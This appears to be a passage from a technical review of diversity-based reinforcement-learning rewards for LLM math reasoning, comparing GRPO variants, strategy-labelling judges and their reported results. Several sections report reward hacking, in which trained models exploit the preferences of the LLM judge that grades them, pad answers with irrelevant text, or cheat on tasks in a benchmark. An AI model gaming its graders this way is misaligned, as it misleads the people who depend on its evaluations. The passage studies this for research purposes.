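effective number = 1 / (sum over i and j of pᵢ pⱼ zᵢⱼ)

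Here pᵢ is the share of solutions of type i, and zᵢⱼ is the similarity between types i and j, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The sum is the average similarity of two solutions drawn at random with replacement.

Suppose the eight solutions are equally common, with a similarity of 0.8 between the two in each decisive-move pair and 0 between all others. Each solution's average similarity to the set, including itself, is (1 + 0.8)/8, or 0.225, so the effective number is 1/0.225, or about 4.4. This is between the decisive-move count of 4, which we would get if the similarity within pairs were 1, and the execution count of 8, which we would get if it were 0.

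The Vendi score, a related measure from machine learning, gives 5.5 for the same similarities. It divides the table of similarities by the number of solutions, finds the eigenvalues λ of the result, and takes the exponential of −Σ λ log λ. Both measures give 4 and 8 at the two extremes but treat partial similarity differently, so their effective numbers are not comparable.

Similarities have an advantage over groups because they don't have to be nested. S3 can be close to S4, which shares its decisive move, and also somewhat close to S1, which shares its field. Also assigning a similarity of 0.2 to the eight pairs that share only a field lowers the effective number under the first formula from 4.4 to 3.6.

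This formula is also less sensitive to splitting errors. If a judge wrongly labels one of 16 same-strategy solutions as entirely different, the plain count rises from 1 to 2, while the effective number rises only to 1.13. But the formula also discounts strategies that are real but rare. If 12 solutions share one strategy and four others each use a different, unrelated one, the effective number is 1.7, although the model found five strategies.

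The result depends heavily on where the similarities come from. Taking them directly from embeddings could make the measure useless, because whole solutions have very similar embeddings. If every pair among eight solutions had a cosine similarity of 0.98, which is within the range Ju and colleagues found for most pairs, the effective number would be 1.02.

Human judgments would be a better source of similarity values. Researchers could ask several people whether two solutions share a strategy and use the fraction who say yes as the similarity. If half the annotators considered S3 and S4 the same, the pair would get 0.5, and no one would have to settle the disagreement. The instructions would still influence the answers, since annotators told to look for broad differences would say "same" more often. Publishing the similarities with the score would let other researchers recalculate the score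 using their own similarities.

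## What happens when strategy counts become a reward

When a strategy count is part of the reward, the labels affect what a model learns to write. If two solutions get different labels, training favours producing both, whether or not the difference matters mathematically.

Most of the methods below build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training with verifiable rewards. GRPO samples several rollouts for each problem, often eight. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, usually divided by the standard deviation. Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

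### How a count becomes a reward

Lee and colleagues add a bonus to the reward of each correct rollout. The simplest bonus is 1/n, where n is the number of correct rollouts in the same strategy group. The table shows this bonus for the eight solutions to the minimum problem.

| Level | Bonus for each solution | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Field | 1/5 for the five algebraic solutions, 1 for S4, 1/2 for S5 and S8 | 3 |
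| Decisive move | 1/2 for every solution | 4 |
| Execution | 1 for every solution | 8 |

A group of n solutions earns a total bonus of n × 1/n = 1, so the total across all groups always equals the number of strategies. But GRPO compares each reward with the average, so only differences between rollouts affect training. At the field level the average bonus is 3/8, which puts the geometric solution 0.625 above average and each algebraic one 0.175 below, so training would favour geometry. At the other two levels all eight bonuses are equal, so they would have no effect on training.

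Fine labels affect the reward more when the rollouts are alike. Suppose seven rollouts differentiate x + 4/x directly, as S5 does, and one first substitutes x = 2u, as S8 does. At the field and decisive-move levels, each earns 1/8. At the execution level, the rollout with the substitution earns 1 and the others earn 1/7, so training favours rescaling the variable. Labels can also be too coarse to favour any strategy. On the coin-toss problem, where the field count is one, field labels would give every correct rollout the same bonus.

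Lee and colleagues also test 1/√n and a smoothed version, √((1 + α)/(n + α)), with α = 2:

| Correct rollouts in the group | 1/n | 1/√n | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The square root gives a higher total reward when solutions are spread evenly across strategies. Two groups of four earn a total of 4.0 under 1/√n, while groups of seven and one earn 3.6. Under 1/n, both splits earn 2. Smoothing narrows the reward gap between rare and common strategies, which is useful because a strategy that appears once in eight rollouts may be rare only by chance.

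Hu and colleagues instead multiply each rollout's advantage by 1/f^α, where f is the size of the rollout's group, including incorrect rollouts, and α is between 0 (plain GRPO) and 1. If all eight rollouts are correct, every advantage is already zero, so this rule would not reward variety among the solutions, however finely they are labeled.

### When a rare strategy fails

The rules differ most in how they treat a wrong answer. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) rewards sets of rollouts. It forms all 70 possible sets of four from eight rollouts, and scores each set by multiplying its share of correct answers by its number of strategies divided by four. A rollout's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets.

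Suppose seven rollouts differentiate directly and reach the right answer, while an eighth substitutes x = 2u and then makes an arithmetic error. The table shows the eighth rollout's advantage under each rule, with α = 1 in Hu and colleagues' rule.

| Rule | Labels group it with the others | Labels separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | −0.33 | −2.65 |
| Orney and colleagues | −0.03 | +0.06 |

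The two rows use different scales, so the effect of the labels is clearest within each row. Under the first rule, labeling the failed attempt as a separate strategy makes its penalty eight times larger, which could discourage a promising strategy that the model can't yet carry out. Under the second rule, the separate label gives the failed attempt a positive advantage instead of a penalty, and the seven correct rollouts get slightly negative advantages.

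Orney and colleagues intend this effect, because a model may need several failed attempts before a new strategy works. The effect makes sense if the eighth rollout tries a new decisive move, but not if it only changes the scale. Their judge may well separate rollouts for such small differences, since it groups two only if they share both an overall strategy and the method at every key step. One of the prompt's examples counts solving |5x − 1| = |3x + 2| by cases and by squaring both sides as two strategies.

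### Rewards based on text

Some methods reward variety in the text instead of using strategy labels. DQO embeds a problem's rollouts, builds a matrix M of the similarities between them, and rewards log det(M + εI), where ε is a small constant. For two rollouts with cosine similarity c, the determinant is close to 1 − c², so it shrinks towards zero as the embeddings become more alike.

DIVER gives a bonus to correct rollouts only. One version rewards wording that overlaps little with the other rollouts, as measured by BLEU. Another rewards the share of a rollout's equations that appear in no other rollout.

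These are the rewards for varied embeddings, wording and equations that Lee and colleagues tested. In the main run of the 3-billion-parameter model, GPT-5.2's counts ranged from 1.519 to 1.884 with these rewards, compared with 1.786 for plain training. The table adds the repeated runs and the larger model:

| Reward | 3B model, average of three runs | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.302 | 1.956 |
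| Correctness only | 1.707 | 1.761 |
| Correctness and varied embeddings (DQO) | 1.690 | 1.508 |
| Correctness and varied wording (DIVER) | 1.613 | 1.524 |
| Correctness and varied equations (DIVER) | 1.753 | 1.573 |

None of the rewards preserved the untrained model's variety. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the differences from plain training were within the variation between runs. With the 7-billion-parameter model, all three counts were lower than with plain training.

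The text did become more varied. Lee and colleagues attributed 80.6% of the rise in DIVER's wording score between training steps 25 and 100 to greater distances between solutions that share a strategy. The other two parts of their breakdown were greater distances between solutions that don't share a strategy and a change in the mix of the two kinds of pair.

That percentage partly reflects how common same-strategy pairs are. If they made up 80% of all pairs and all distances grew equally, they would account for 80% of the gain. The result for equations is more informative because it compares separate sets of four solutions. Equation variety rose sharply in sets with one strategy and stayed fairly steady in sets with two.

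Text rewards can also lead a model to add irrelevant text. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* tested a reward for four-word sequences that appear in no other rollout. Some rollouts switched language, and another gave its boxed answer and then discussed which parts were tough, what it had learned and how hard the problem was. Those additions count as variety under the reward but don't change the solution, even at the execution level.

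### Learning which solutions are the same

The same study's main method, DARLING, compares rollouts using its trained equivalence classifier instead of word sequences. It multiplies each rollout's reward by the share of the other rollouts that differ from it. With field labels on the eight solutions, that share is 7/7 for the geometric solution, 6/7 for each calculus solution and 3/7 for each algebraic one. With decisive-move labels, it is 6/7 for all eight.

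The classifier learned from labels by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which judged pairs of solutions written by eight models. It matched Llama on 89% of 200 held-out pairs, but the study doesn't report how often either agrees with people on mathematics. Llama's prompt also tells it to distinguish strategies finely, counting two solutions with the same general approach as different if they differ meaningfully in crucial intermediate steps or manipulations.

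The table gives average results for Qwen3-4B on four sets of competition problems.

| Reward | Correct on one attempt | Problems solved at least once in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × new four-word sequences | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Correctness × learned grouping | 26.9% | 61.0% |

DARLING also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but doing that alone barely changed either figure, so the gains probably come from the learned grouping. A 14-billion-parameter model showed similar gains of 1.9 points with one attempt and 10.2 points with 128. Three of the four problem sets have only 30 problems each, so a few problems can change their averages considerably.

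The study treated success over many attempts as a sign of variety, rather than counting strategies in the math solutions. But attempts that share a decisive move can still fail at different steps, so variety in execution alone might produce gains in this success.

### Rewards from an LLM judge

Hu and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a larger model from the same family as the judge in each case. They measured the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts and averaged it over all values of k up to a limit. For Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the averages were as follows:

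| Training | Up to 64 attempts | Up to 128 | Up to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 0.207 | 0.302 |
| Correctness only | 0.116 | 0.184 | 0.273 |
| With weights for rare strategies | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.335 |

Plain training lowered these averages, while the weighted version raised them above the untrained model's. The set has 60 problems, so the gap between the two trained models in the last column is about four problems. The advantage was less consistent on the much harder math questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where the weighted and untrained models tied at 0.291 for up to 256 attempts.

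Hu and colleagues also report that their training kept the model's word choices less predictable, but they themselves argue that individual words can vary without changing the strategy. Their hand check of human methods compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so it can't show whether training with the weights led to more strategies than plain training would have.

Lee and colleagues tested strategy variety more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with their three bonuses, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge during training, and then had GPT-5.2, a held-out judge, count the strategies. The last column gives the share of OlympiadBench problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

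| Training | Strategies, held-out judge | Strategies, training judge | Solved in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 2.031 | 60.3% |
| Correctness only | 1.786 | 1.702 | 64.4% |
| With 1/√n | 1.426 | 1.657 | 65.0% |
| With smoothed bonus | 1.499 | 1.786 | 64.3% |
| With 1/n | 1.492 | 1.708 | 66.2% |

The held-out judge counted fewer strategies after training with any of the three bonuses than after plain training. With the 1/√n bonus, its count was 38% lower than for the untrained model, while the training judge's count was 18% lower. The training judge counted fewer strategies than GPT-5.2 for the untrained model, but more for all three models trained with a bonus.

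Lee and colleagues conclude that the models learned to exploit the training judge's preferences. The judge's instructions to merge solutions when in doubt did not prevent this. Such a rule may make wrong splits less common, but a rollout that is wrongly split off still earns a larger bonus. If eight correct rollouts share a strategy and the judge wrongly separates one, that rollout's 1/n bonus rises from 0.13 to 1, and training then favours whatever wording caused the mistake.

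The reversal between judges is weak evidence of exploitation, because a reversal also occurred when neither judge was used in training. GPT-5.2 counted more strategies than Claude Sonnet 5 for the untrained model but fewer for the model rewarded for varied wording. GPT-5.2 may merge reworded solutions more readily. The published Claude counts don't cover the models trained with a judge, so those models have no count from a third judge.

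The evidence that the bonuses failed to increase variety is stronger. Even by the training judge's counts, only the smoothed version was clearly above plain training, by 0.08 strategies, and all three were below the untrained model.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The two studies are easier to reconcile if we consider what each result measured. The table includes the study by Orney and colleagues, who also used a judge as part of the reward.

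| | Hu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Orney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, billions of parameters | 7 or 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Training judge, billions of parameters | 32 or 72 | 35 | 4 |
| Judge's instructions | High-level differences only | Merge when in doubt | Separate by overall strategy and key steps |
| Main evidence | Success over many attempts | Strategies counted by a held-out judge | Success over many attempts, and strategies counted by the training judge |
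| Reported human check of the training judge's groups | None | None | None |

Lee and colleagues checked their held-out judge against people, but report no such check for the Qwen judge that supplied the rewards. The Qwen judge had nearly 12 times as many parameters as the trained model, a higher ratio than in any of Hu and colleagues' experiments, so its relative size doesn't explain the poor result.

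Lee and colleagues' 1/n bonus raised success over 32 attempts from 64.4% to 66.2%, which would be a modest gain by Hu and colleagues' measure. But a model can solve more problems while using fewer strategies on each. Hu and colleagues' models may have done this too, or their larger size and the different judges and rule may have preserved variety. To find out, one could use a held-out judge to count strategies in rollouts from the models trained with and without the weights.

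Orney and colleagues report that the number of strategies among correct rollouts rose steadily during training. But the same Qwen3-4B judge supplied both the reward and the count, so the count would also rise if the model had learned to exploit the judge. The model's success rate over many attempts also improved, and that measure doesn't depend on the judge, although more varied answers also allow more lucky guesses.

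Their experiment shows that the reward formula matters as well as the labels. They compared their set-based rule with a per-rollout bonus that used the same judge and prompt. With the bonus, the strategy count stayed roughly flat, and by 32 attempts the untrained model had begun to solve more problems than the model trained with the bonus. The set-based rule did better on both measures.

In another of their tests, the model had to find a pair (x, y) satisfying an equation such as y = x² + 3x + 7. The pairs (1, 11) and (2, 17) counted as different strategies, although both come from the same method. A large count in this test measures variety in answers, which is below even the execution level.

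### Using a held-out judge

A second judge not used in training can reveal whether the model is exploiting the first. *Poly-EPO* guards against one simple form of exploitation by having the judge put gibberish and unsupported guesses in a separate group that doesn't count. This rule can't catch a real solution that the judge puts in the wrong group.

Studies of other judge-based rewards suggest that the problem is general. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that models easily learn to exploit LLM judges of math answers during training, and that the exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, not strange text. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models with small judges and graded them with a much larger one. The training judges' scores kept rising, but the larger judge's scores eventually fell. They fell very low for models trained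 with judges that didn't reason before scoring. For models trained with reasoning judges, they peaked higher and fell less.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, stopping training when the two judges began to diverge would have left little time to learn anything, because the judges' counts reversed order within the first few steps. A held-out judge is therefore more useful for evaluating a reward than for repairing it.

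The evaluation can also be blind. Yeo and colleagues don't tell their judge which method trained the model or whether the answer is correct, and they shuffle the summaries from all the methods together before grouping them. The judge therefore can't favour a method by name, and the same set of groups is used for every method, though a systematic difference in writing style could still affect the result.

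### Requiring several judges to agree

Another proposal is to reward a difference only if several judges confirm it. If two judges each wrongly separated 5% of same-strategy pairs, and their errors were independent, both would wrongly separate only 0.25% of those pairs. But judges often make the same mistakes, and training would favour those shared mistakes.

No study appears to have tried this with strategy labels. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of models that operate computer interfaces, describes a system that queries a judge several times and accepts a task as complete only if the verdicts are unanimous. This greatly reduced false positives, but the survey still describes keeping judges reliable throughout training as an open problem.

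Requiring two judges to agree may help little on hard cases. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two LLM judges assessed whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks, and people reviewed a sample chosen for difficulty. Each judge matched the human label on 19 of 25 cases. The judges agreed with each other on 23 cases and matched the human label on 18 of those. Requiring agreement raised accuracy only from 76% to 78%, because the judges shared five of the six errors each made.

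Requiring agreement also makes the labels coarser, since any one judge can cancel a difference by grouping two solutions together. The combined answers may also not form consistent groups. If one judge groups only S2 with S3 and another groups only S3 with S4, they agree only that S2 and S4 differ. S3 then counts as the same as both, which again fits no partition. A reward like DARLING's can still use such answers, because it needs only the share of other solutions that each solution differs from. S2 and S4 would each score 1/2, and S3 would score 0.

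### Partial credit by level

A reward can also give more credit for a new decisive move than for a new execution. For example, it could add 90% of the decisive-move bonus to 10% of the execution bonus. If seven solutions take the derivative directly and one first substitutes x = 2u, the one with the substitution would earn 0.21 and each of the others 0.13. This gap is a tenth of the gap under execution labels alone.

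GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation can undo this. If all eight rollouts are correct, their rewards differ only in the bonuses. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the lone substitution solution an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, however small the gap was. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* warns that this division magnifies tiny differences in noisy rewards. Partial credit therefore needs a version of GRPO without the division.

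The closest test of rewarding variety at two levels comes from *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026), which trained models on industrial optimization problems. Rewarding different overall strategies mainly improved success over eight attempts, while rewarding different implementations within a strategy mainly improved success on a single attempt. Using both rewards gave the best balance. Different implementations may therefore be worth some reward, although the result might not carry over to written math solutions.

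Partial credit works only if the scores for each level stay separate. The judge in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) scores a set of 32 solutions from 0 to 10 for variety in reasoning flow, formulas and overall approach, then averages the three scores. Averaging makes it hard to tell a change in the order of steps from a change of approach. If the average were used as a reward, a model could raise it by varying whichever of the three is easiest to vary.

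Training can also preserve variety without rewarding a strategy count. *DyJR* (2026) reuses rollouts from earlier in training to keep alternatives from disappearing, so training has no strategy judge to exploit. GPT-5.6-sol grouped 16 solutions to each of 50 problems and found more strategies from the DyJR model than from one trained with plain GRPO, but fewer than from the untrained model. The count includes coherent strategies that led to wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many of the preserved strategies worked.
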